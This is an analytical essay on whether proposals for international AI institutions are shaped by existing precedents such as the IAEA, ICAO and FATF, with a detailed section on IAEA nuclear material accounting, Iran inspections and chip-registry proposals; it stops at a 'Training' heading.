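# Precedent bias in typologies of international AI institutions

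## The claim, and the five organisations it concerns

Scholars, companies and United Nations advisers have proposed international institutions to govern artificial intelligence by setting safety standards, studying the risks, inspecting the largest projects or spreading the benefits to poorer countries. Most of these writers explain their proposals by pointing to an organisation that already does something similar in another field. Five organisations recur: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European Organisation for Nuclear Research (CERN), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Writers who survey many possible institutions usually sort them into a typology, a small set of types each defined by what the institution would do.

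Precedent bias is the hypothesis that typologies of international AI institutions leave out some features because the existing organisations they are modelled on lack them. On this view, the IAEA is a poor model for governing software because it was built around uranium. The hypothesis could be true for some of the organisations, such as the IAEA, but false for others, such as FATF.

### The five organisations

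The IAEA dates from 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Under a system known as safeguards, its inspectors visit civilian power plants and research reactors to check that no government is moving nuclear material into a weapons programme. Its members are all states, and there were 181 of them in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

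Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess what scientists know about climate change. Thousands of scientists contribute to each full assessment, which takes six to seven years, and the 195 member governments approve the final report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the panel as ostensibly policy-neutral, meaning that it does not tell countries what to do about its findings.

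CERN runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory. It started in 1952 in unused offices at the University of Copenhagen, according to Siegele's article for The Economist, *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*. Its member states pool their efforts on research too large for one country, and it has no regulatory role.

ICAO sets technical standards for international air transport. Governments signed its founding convention in 1944, the organisation was established in 1947, and it now has 193 member states. It audits how well those states apply its standards in their law and practice, but does not audit airlines or manufacturers.

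The G7 group of rich democracies created FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its remit later grew to include the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. FATF writes standards, rates countries' laws against them and lists the countries that do not cooperate. Private banks tend to reduce their exposure to listed countries. FATF is an informal group of governments with no founding treaty, but many non-member states adopt its standards.

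These descriptions are of mature organisations, some of which took a long time to develop. Siegele notes that ICAO's members talked for decades before the organisation began to set air-traffic rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the first IAEA safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. A writer who uses the IAEA as a model therefore has to choose a period of its history, and nearly always means the recent one.

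### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

Proposals based on these models predate the rush of 2023. In 2018 France and Canada envisaged an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI, which by 2024 still had far less authority than the IPCC. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders took up the idea of using such precedents. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a historical precedent for regulating technology, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* On 22 May he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI systems dramatically more capable than even human-level general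 AI. They proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources should answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea three weeks later. According to VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*, he told reporters on 12 June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he liked because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, even if limited ones. He added that only the member states could create it. On 18 July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC (Guterres 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

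With several models under discussion, a typology helps because "should there be an AI agency?" is too coarse a question to answer. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), a post for Google DeepMind, divides it into three: which benefits and risks need international management, what functions those require (such as setting standards or monitoring compliance), and which organisations could best perform them. The paper behind that post, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), groups such functions into four possible institutions, partly because each grouping has precedents in existing organisations. A precedent shows that governments have agreed to that combination of tasks before, so they might again.

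The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos, covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them under seven models, with 35 commonly invoked examples. Maas and Villalobos distinguish writers who model a new institution on a past or existing one from those who argue that the past mostly offers no adequate pattern and try to invent something. The review concentrates on the first group.

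The models are still in use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was still citing the IAEA as a guide in 2025, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies on the seven-model typology, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) still takes its institutional references from nuclear safety, climate science and public health. Any gaps in the 2023 typologies may well have carried over into later work.

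### The claim as a causal argument

Critics of the "IAEA for AI" appeared within weeks. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argued that nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can detect even in trace amounts, while AI is software and has no such signature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found the same differences repeatedly cited, including that AI is intangible software, progresses quickly and is dominated by private industry.

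Precedent bias goes further than any of this. To say that AI differs from uranium is to say that an analogy fits badly. Precedent bias is a claim about what authors wrote down and why, and it takes several steps to get there:

1. The authors of typologies derive their types largely from existing organisations.
2. Those organisations took their shape from their own subjects. The IAEA has countable physical materials to inspect. ICAO and the IPCC deal with things that change slowly enough for long procedures. In most of the five, governments are the only members.
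3. AI is different on each count: much of it nobody can count or inspect like uranium, it changes fast, and companies lead its development.
4. Therefore the typologies lack functions suited to those features of AI, and they lack them *because* the precedents did.

The critics' evidence bears almost entirely on the third step. Nobody seriously disputes it in outline, but its first part is weaker than it sounds, because training the most capable models (frontier AI) depends on physical chips and data centres, known as compute. OpenAI's founders had this in mind from the start, writing that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making their agency feasible. This may answer the problem of intangibility, or it may show that authors are drawn to the one part of AI that resembles uranium. That question concerns the IAEA in particular.

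The claim depends on the word "because" in the last step, which implies that the same authors would have left less out if they had started from different organisations, or from none. A bad fit between AI and the IAEA does not establish that, since an author can use a clumsy comparison and still produce a complete list of functions.

The second step also applies unevenly across the organisations. FATF has no physical material to inspect, so its use as a precedent does not explain a reliance on counting things, though it may explain other omissions. The IPCC is formally a body of governments, but scientists from industry can write and review its reports in a personal capacity. The three alleged gaps (countable materials, slow technology and state-only membership) apply to different organisations in different degrees, so each organisation is considered separately.

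Hatz also directly challenges the causal step. She argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the two fields differ. It warns authors off policies that would fail for AI, and it makes drastic ideas respectable, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. If that is right, a precedent can widen what authors consider as well as narrow it. However, her review covers work that engages with nuclear history in some depth, and the benefit may not extend to typologies that give each organisation a line or a footnote. The Carnegie Endowment complained in 2024 that people who list institutional analogies for AI had "seldom interrogated the relevance of these models in any detail".

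### Omissions and acknowledged limits

An omission is a function, actor or risk that a typology leaves out, whereas an acknowledged limit is a weakness that the authors name but do not design around. The claim is much weaker for acknowledged limits, because this kind of bias is supposed to work by keeping something out of view. An author who writes that AI standards may become outdated before an international committee can agree on them has seen the problem despite the aviation precedent.

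The three alleged gaps are often acknowledged. Guterres, one of the best-known advocates of the three models, acknowledged all of the gaps within about five weeks. In June he said that a norm set one day could be out of date the next. In the same July speech in which he commended the models, he told the Security Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and that the private sector's leading role has few parallels in other strategic technologies. Ho is as blunt, writing that the technologies emerging from AI "will be unlike aviation, particle physics, or nuclear technology".

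A general admission of incompleteness does not make a specific omission an acknowledged limit, though. Ho and colleagues say that their taxonomy of functions is not exhaustive, but they do not say what it leaves out. Some apparent gaps are also not real ones. The same paper allows for company membership, because it says its standard-setting organisation could be "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder", the latter meaning that companies or civil society groups would hold seats beside governments.

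A weaker version of precedent bias is still plausible. The authors may have seen the difficulties but, with no worked example to copy, stated the problem and moved on. This is hard to distinguish from the simpler possibility that the problems are difficult and nobody has solved them.

### What each explanation predicts

If precedent bias explains the omissions, they should match what the model organisations lack, and there should be fewer of them when authors use other models or none. One way to check is to consider the International Labour Organization, where each country's delegation to the annual conference has two government representatives, one employers' representative and one workers' representative. An author who started from that model should find it natural to give companies a seat at an AI body. A problem-first framework, which derives its list of functions from the features of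 AI instead of from existing organisations, should have fewer still of the alleged gaps. If such frameworks have the same gaps, precedent did not cause them.

Political feasibility is a rival explanation, on which authors leave out what governments would refuse, whichever organisations they cite. Governments would have refused a good deal in 2023. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible, and he saw no such agreement about AI. Feasibility and precedent bias predict different omissions when a model organisation has a power that governments would resist giving to an AI body, such as the IAEA's power to inspect. If typologies that cite the IAEA omit inspection or describe it vaguely, the IAEA precedent does not explain why. However, Maas and Villalobos warn that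 proposals for new institutions, especially those that draw on organisations "set up decades ago", often underestimate how far states now prefer to extend or adapt what already exists. That warning should not be needed if authors were already limiting their proposals to what governments would accept.

The other rival explanation is that omissions follow the writers' fields and employers, whichever organisations they cite. Lawyers would neglect technical functions, for example, and company staff would go easy on constraints that bind companies. This could matter for Ho and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as university academics. An essay from the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development (CIRSD) observed a similar pattern in the 2023 debate, in which AI specialists and industry figures promoted an IAEA for AI and nuclear specialists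 argued against it. This evidence is at most suggestive, because the split was over whether a model fits rather than what a typology leaves out. A proper test would compare authors from different fields who cite the same organisations. Their omissions should differ if background explains them and look alike if precedent does.

Some omissions will not help to distinguish between the three explanations. For example, all three would predict a typology with nothing on military AI, because the IAEA's safeguards inspections deal with civilian facilities, the major military powers have resisted restrictions on autonomous weapons, and researchers at AI companies mostly think about commercial models.

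One explanation can also lead to the other, because authors choose their precedents for reasons. The three models that Guterres named in July are all within the UN system, and his list omits CERN and FATF, which are outside it. A Secretary-General would naturally look within the UN first. If an author's job determines the choice of precedent, and the precedent then affects what the author omits, both explanations are partly right. We could tell how much the precedent added only by comparing typologies from the same kind of author that use different precedents.

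## How three typologies were built from existing organisations

A typology of AI institutions can start from needs, by working out what has to be done and then looking for organisations that already do it, or from existing organisations, by listing the functions they perform. Precedent bias should be stronger in a typology that starts from organisations, because it would leave out any function that none of them performs. Ho and colleagues started from needs in July 2023, whereas Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) started from organisations. Maas and Villalobos sorted existing proposals. If precedents cause the gaps in these typologies, the gaps should appear at the step where each typology introduced existing organisations.

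### Functions first, organisations second

Ho and colleagues give two broad reasons for acting internationally. The benefits of AI may not reach countries that lack computing power, internet access or trained people. The harms can cross borders, since someone in one country can use a model from another to design a chemical weapon or write malicious code. They conclude that spreading the benefits requires some agreement about what AI can offer, ways to distribute access, and perhaps systems built for communities that companies neglect. To reduce the risks, they call for safety research, common standards and help in applying them.

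They add two functions by looking further ahead. If training becomes so cheap that many people can build dangerous systems, governments might try to control inputs such as chips. If states are lenient with their own developers for fear of falling behind, agreements between them may need someone to monitor compliance.

Ho and colleagues derive eight functions with almost no reference to existing organisations. They then group these functions into four institutions and cite similar existing bodies for each.

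| Proposed institution | Functions | Bodies cited as precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Building consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC; IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity; the UN Environment Programme's ozone panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Setting standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, controlling inputs | ICAO; IAEA; FATF; the International Telecommunication Union; the International Maritime Organization (IMO) |
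| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing frontier AI, distributing access | Gavi; the Global Fund; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank; the Atomic Development Authority, a proposal from the 1940s |
| AI Safety Project | Conducting safety research | CERN; ITER, the international fusion project |

This set is wider than the five organisations that dominate the debate. Gavi supports vaccination in low-income countries, partly by negotiating bulk contracts with drug companies, and the Global Fund fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Ho and colleagues cite these two public-private partnerships as precedents for an institution that might itself contract with private developers for access to their systems.

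Because the functions come before the organisations, a function that disappeared between the two steps would be a sign of precedent bias. Seven of the eight functions carry over intact, and the eighth, controlling inputs, carries over partly. The authors assign it to the Governance Organization in their summary table, but their description of that organisation mentions it only as possible inspections of data centres and as an incentive, since states that join might get computing resources that others do not.

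The authors' caution explains this better than the precedents do. They warn that controlling the ingredients of a general-purpose technology involves significant trade-offs. One precedent, the Atomic Development Authority, would have held a monopoly over nuclear activities, which is about as strong a control on inputs as anyone has proposed.

However, Ho and colleagues may not have developed their argument in the order they present it. Someone who knows the IAEA well may see inspection as a need because the IAEA inspects. The discussion of monitoring gives some support to this. The least intrusive option is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. An organisation could also check whether countries have adopted the right rules, as FATF, ICAO and the IMO do. The most intrusive option is to detect and inspect large data centres, which Ho and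 colleagues compare to IAEA safeguards. Every option has a precedent, so precedents may have shaped what they meant by monitoring, even if precedents were not the reason they listed it.

### Sorting other people's proposals

Maas and Villalobos sorted only proposals for new institutions. They set aside three other approaches to international AI governance: relying on national laws that have effects abroad, applying existing international law to AI, and adapting existing organisations.

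They sorted these proposals into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits and access

For each model, they describe its function, list the organisations writers commonly cite, suggest others that writers have overlooked, review the AI proposals and collect the criticisms.

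This typology uses precedents mainly as examples of its models, and one organisation can be an example of several. The IAEA is a common example of policy coordination and of enforcement, and its fuel bank is an example of distributing benefits. Saying that an author "followed the IAEA" therefore doesn't specify which function the author took from it.

The 24 underexplored examples partly remedy precedent bias. They include the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which maintains international food standards; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons; and the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency. An author who consulted this list would have more functions to copy, but would still find it hard to identify a function that no existing organisation performs.

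A gap in a literature review also differs as evidence from a gap in one team's design, because reviewers cannot report many proposals for an AI court if few people have made them. This makes the review the best of the three documents for judging the field as a whole, but a poor guide to how any one author arrived at a list. Maas and Villalobos add that most proposals are vague about the attributes an institution would need. Some functions may therefore be missing only because an author named an existing organisation as a model and gave no further detail.

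### Functions taken from organisations

Microsoft took its organisations from the public debate of 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, write that the acronyms appearing in AI policy discussions made them curious. They chose ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC, FATF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for risks to the global financial system. In October 2023 the company held a one-day workshop at its Redmond campus with people who had studied or worked with these organisations, and then published a chapter by each expert or pair of experts.

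From this material Microsoft "distilled" four functions, and it charted which organisations perform each:

- monitoring and managing globally significant risks (the IAEA and the FSB)
- setting standards and getting countries to implement them consistently (ICAO, the IAEA, FATF, the FSB and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks)
- building technical understanding and scientific consensus (the IPCC)
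- widening access to the resources that AI research requires and to the technology's benefits (CERN and the IAEA)

A function made this list only if the chosen organisations perform it and AI needs it. The second condition can remove functions that are irrelevant to AI, but the procedure has no step for finding needs that none of the organisations meets. According to the foreword, even the three goals for the functions (managing global risks, making national regulations compatible and spreading the benefits) came after the organisations, so this list should be at least as likely as any other to show precedent bias.

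The company concluded that asking which functions of several organisations apply to AI was more useful than asking which organisation is the best analogy. This guards against a crude form of the bias by making an AI body less likely to inherit the peculiarities of the IAEA or ICAO, but it does not address a gap that all the chosen organisations share.

Microsoft's list is similar to that of Ho and colleagues, despite their opposite starting points. Both include scientific consensus, standards, monitoring and access. The main additions in Ho and colleagues' list are safety research, frontier AI development and control of inputs, though Microsoft assigns safety research to a proposed network of national AI safety institutes. The similarity suggests that the starting point matters less than the claim implies. It could also mean that Ho and colleagues had the usual organisations in mind from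 the start. The two documents alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Companies, speed and things to count

Judging by these documents, the three alleged gaps are mostly acknowledged limits, and Ho and colleagues do include companies as members. Their Collaborative would be a public-private partnership. They note that CERN and ITER, the precedents for their Safety Project, are intergovernmental but that the project "need not be", and they expect AI companies and civil society groups to help lead it alongside governments such as those of the United States and Britain. Only the Commission is plainly intergovernmental.

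The authors never say how many votes a company would have or whether it could block a rule that binds it. For the Governance Organization, they concede that it is unclear which procedures would be legitimate and effective while including the important stakeholders. This looks like the weaker version of precedent bias, except that Gavi and the Global Fund might have served as worked examples. The authors use them to explain how to distribute a technology but don't discuss how companies share in running them.

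Invited experts make the same criticism in Microsoft's volume. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter, calls the agency's distance from industry a flaw and suggests the International Labour Organization as an alternative model. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who wrote on CERN, thinks companies could be observers or associates of an AI organisation, since full membership would raise new governance problems. Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona ask how an AI version of the IPCC could use knowledge that companies keep private. Microsoft's own framework gives companies many duties but no seats. Developers would notify their home governments before training a highly capable model, and firms that rent out computing power would check that their customers had done so. Governments would make the agreement and share the information.

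All three documents also acknowledge that speed is a problem. Ho and colleagues warn that international standard-setting is slow while frontier AI develops quickly and unpredictably. They suggest working with faster expert bodies, using expedited procedures and letting smaller groups of states deal with urgent risks first. They also doubt their own Commission for this reason, writing that the pace of change may call for less formal scientific panels. These suggestions are sensible, but each gets only a sentence or two, and none becomes a function or an institution in the typology.

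Microsoft accepts that formal standards take a long time to agree and proposes interim guidance on best practice, which could later inform the standards. Julia Morse, whose chapter compares the organisations, advises governments to begin with narrow topics on which they already agree, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons. Maas and Villalobos ask what rules should govern changes to an institution's mandate as AI develops, but do not answer the question.

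Ho and colleagues, like OpenAI's founders, rely on tracking computing power for countability. But they also cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate it falls to a hundredth in four years, and a project that once needed a conspicuous data centre may no longer need one. As a partial answer, they suggest that the Collaborative could use its own AI systems defensively, for example to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure or detect disinformation. They think this would be especially useful once many people can train dangerous models. Defensive use requires no counting, and it is perhaps the paper's clearest case of a task that comes from the features of AI rather than from a precedent such as a vaccine fund or a fuel bank.

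Microsoft also relies on computing power. In 2024 the United States required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU set its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10²⁵. Microsoft likewise acknowledges that such thresholds do not directly measure dangerous capabilities and will need revision as algorithms become more efficient. It expects direct tests of capability to supplement or replace them.

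Ho and colleagues raise another difference from the precedents. Billions of people already use AI every day, which was never true of nuclear material. They would therefore confine the Governance Organization mainly to advanced systems that pose significant global risks. They admit that this boundary will be hard to draw, because models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They openly choose this restriction, although it leaves most of the AI that people use outside the organisation's remit.

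### Emergencies and disputes

The clearer omissions are emergency response and dispute settlement, neither of which is among the alleged gaps. None of the eight functions in Ho and colleagues' paper is about responding to an AI emergency. Maas and Villalobos discuss that paper's four institutions under five of their seven models, and emergency response is not one of the five. Omitting emergency response is odd because Ho and colleagues include accidents with serious global consequences among the risks. They also omitted it while still deriving functions from needs, before grouping anything by precedent, so precedents could have caused the omission only by influencing their idea of what was needed.

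Maas and Villalobos found "relatively limited numbers of proposals" for emergency response in the wider literature too. The two they describe are a Global Foresight Observatory, which would help countries prepare for the effects of new technologies, and a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would coordinate national regulators to keep the peace during rapid change driven by AI. Some proposals they class as enforcement also have an emergency role, such as an agency that would give early warning of dangerous AI systems.

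Microsoft, whose method looks the most exposed to precedent bias, does include the function, based on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments created after the 2008 financial crisis. Microsoft argues that the crisis happened even though banks were already subject to international standards, so someone also has to watch for new risks and coordinate a response. It gives little detail beyond saying that governments should share information and be ready to act quickly. Ho and colleagues, who did not cite the FSB, left the function out. Precedent bias would produce this difference, but the precedent also added something that an analysis of needs had missed.

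A 1986 convention under the IAEA set up a procedure for early notification of nuclear accidents. Maas and Villalobos list it among the examples that nobody had yet invoked for AI, although the literature often refers to the IAEA. Writers who borrowed the agency's inspections left out an accident procedure it already had, so they did not inherit that gap from the IAEA.

The evidence from dispute settlement is similarly mixed. Maas and Villalobos list 13 kinds of organisation that writers on AI rarely propose, including international courts and bodies that arbitrate between states. Their review contains two exceptions. Gutierrez proposes an arbitration board to hear complaints from member states and from AI developers contesting an official warning about their systems. Nemitz proposes a treaty enforced by an international court. Gutierrez cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system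 as a model, and Nemitz cites the law of the sea, which has its own tribunal. Both writers started from a precedent that has a court or similar body, and both proposed one. This fits the claim, but there are only two cases, and the writers may have chosen those precedents because they already wanted a court.

ICAO is evidence against the claim. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain in their chapter for Microsoft that ICAO's council can decide disputes between member states about the aviation convention, and a state can appeal. States rarely use the procedure because their bilateral agreements usually offer a quicker one. Ho and colleagues cite ICAO and Microsoft devotes a chapter to it, yet neither typology includes dispute settlement among its functions. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Microsoft explains the omission. They may have overlooked the procedure or judged it not worth copying.

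## The IAEA: a system built to count material

If precedent bias exists, it should appear in proposals modelled on the IAEA. Safeguards, the agency's best-known work, depend on a material that inspectors can weigh, so an author who copied them closely would look for something in AI to count. Many authors have chosen chips. It is harder to say whether they did so because of the IAEA, and the answer depends on what safeguards do in practice.

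### From declaration to inspection

A government under safeguards first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has, how much and where, and supplies the design of each plant that handles it. The plant's operator then divides the site into "material balance areas", zones in which it can measure everything that goes in or out. For each zone the operator keeps a ledger, and from time to time it measures what is physically there. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls the gap between the ledger and the measurement "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

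MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the ending stock expected from the ledger.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for separate items such as fuel assemblies, which can be counted. Liquids and powders are harder to account for, because some material sticks to the pipes and every instrument has some error. Inspectors expect some MUF at plants that handle them and check whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

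The IAEA measures missing material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates.

How often inspectors need to check material depends on how quickly a government could turn it into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, assuming the government has everything else ready. A single annual visit would therefore come far too late to catch a theft of plutonium metal. The timeliness goal at a plant is to be able to conclude that nobody abruptly removed a significant quantity during the year.

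About 200 inspectors do this work on site, according to Findlay's chapter for Microsoft. They compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, take samples and test the operator's instruments. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The agency also plans for cheating, such as an operator putting dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have left.

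Companies take part in this system without being members. The operator keeps records of its nuclear material, a national authority reports to the agency, and the agency checks both. To protect trade secrets, safeguards agreements let a government ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself. AI companies that want to hide how they train their models might accept something similar.

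### A reprocessing plant in numbers

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle 800 tons of spent fuel a year and recover up to 8 tons of plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The campaign group SRS Watch (2023) cites a lower estimate of 6.6 tons from Japan's electricity companies, and reports that the plant, due in 1997, was still unfinished at the end of 2022.

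Suppose that such a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg inside spent fuel, sends out 7,900 kg and measures 540 kg at the end. Then:

MUF = (500 + 8,000 − 7,900) − 540 = 60 kg

A MUF of 60 kg is seven and a half significant quantities, but nobody could conclude from it that anything was missing. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation) when a plant of this kind closes its balance. On 8,000 kg that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the MUF is well within the expected uncertainty.

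Reliable detection requires an even larger discrepancy. If inspectors want false alarms in no more than one year in twenty, they have to ignore any MUF below about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. If they also want a 95% chance of catching a diversion, the diversion has to exceed that threshold by another 1.65 standard deviations, for a total of about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The electricity companies' lower figure reduces this to about 27. For inspectors to detect the loss of a single significant quantity with the same confidence, the plant would have to close its annual balance to within about 0.03%.

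This calculation overstates the problem somewhat. The 1% figure is based on operating experience from the 1970s, and modern instruments may do better. The operator can also close the balance more often. With monthly balances, the same 1% would apply to about 667 kg, so the standard deviation would fall below 7 kg. Even then, a diversion would have to reach about 22 kg in a month for inspectors to have the same chance of catching it, and a scale that always reads slightly high produces errors that add up from month to month. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, argues that inspectors would struggle to distinguish the diversion of 1% of Rokkasho's plutonium from routine accounting discrepancies. This is a fair point about accounting, but the agency also relies on seals, cameras and inspectors, partly because the accounts alone are not good enough.

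Writers on AI tend to contrast uranium, which can be counted, with software, which cannot. The contrast is real, but at the plants that matter most, the IAEA's count of nuclear material is uncertain by enough to make several bombs.

### Forty years of additions

The agency did not start out with these powers. Findlay recounts that Eisenhower proposed a clearing house that would collect nuclear material from the advanced countries and pass it to others for peaceful use. The agency never operated that way, partly because more countries started their own programmes and the United States began supplying others directly. Early safeguards were voluntary and applied to material that one country supplied to another. They became mandatory for states without nuclear weapons in 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force, while the five official nuclear powers have voluntary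 agreements.

For two more decades inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The discovery in 1991 of a secret weapons programme in Iraq exposed the weakness of this approach, since a government can account correctly for all the material it declares and build a bomb somewhere else. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the model Additional Protocol in 1997. Governments that adopt it give the agency more information and wider access, which help it look for undeclared material and activities. If the agency finds no sign of either, and no sign that declared material has been diverted, it can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion about a country in 1999, 42 years after its founding.

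The protocol is still voluntary. Most states have adopted it, but Findlay names Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among those that have not.

It took four decades and one serious failure to build the IAEA that AI proposals take as their model, and an AI agency may not have that long to develop. The Iraqi case also suggests that such an agency would find it harder to detect the data centres companies don't declare than to check the ones they do.

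### Iran since June 2025

Safeguards also depend on access, as the lack of it in Iran shows. Before the attacks of June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

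On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it the next day. Israel's bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, began on the day of the planned inspection. Seventeen months afterwards the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

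Attempts to resume inspections mostly failed. Iran and the agency agreed on a process in Cairo in September 2025, but by November inspectors had visited only some of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the seven that the attacks had hit. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement after the agency's board passed a resolution against the country, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In a letter dated 2 February, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and included further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

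The situation had barely improved by November 2026. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

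A gap like this is so hard to repair partly because, in the MUF formula, the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. Once inspectors miss a measurement, every later balance lacks a reliable starting point. The agency expects that re-establishing a complete record will be long and difficult.

An AI agency that counted chips would have this problem from the start, because companies have already bought millions of them and nobody has verified an opening inventory. A gap in inspectors' access could also do more lasting damage than it does with uranium. Recovering missing uranium largely solves the problem, but a developer who trains a dangerous model during the gap can keep a copy after handing back every chip.

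### Chips in place of uranium

Two of the works that Hatz reviews argued for counting chips. Baker (2023) studied how states verify nuclear arms control and argued that verification for AI might be manageable if it focuses on things inspectors can check, such as chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued that hardware gives governments more leverage than data or algorithms because it is tangible and a few companies dominate its supply chain. Hatz reports that they also described the limits of the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder for inspectors to detect because they are not radioactive, and releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has no nuclear equivalent.

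Later proposals added mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield points out that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would start with a registry and a unique identifier for every advanced chip, then add random audits and, later, features built into the chips. Only countries that complied with an international agency's safeguards could import the chips.

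Belfield suggests checking data centres' usage reports against inspections, much as nuclear inspectors check an operator's ledger against the physical stock. He also describes a scheme from Shavit (2023) in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

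Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues go further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), proposing a "pause button" for large training runs. They would combine a chip registry and checks on buyers with production limits and hardware that caps the number of operations. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready.

In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate items that can carry serial numbers, so a registry should balance exactly, with no equivalent of the 80 kg of measurement error at Rokkasho, but it is difficult to interpret what the count means.

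#### Training

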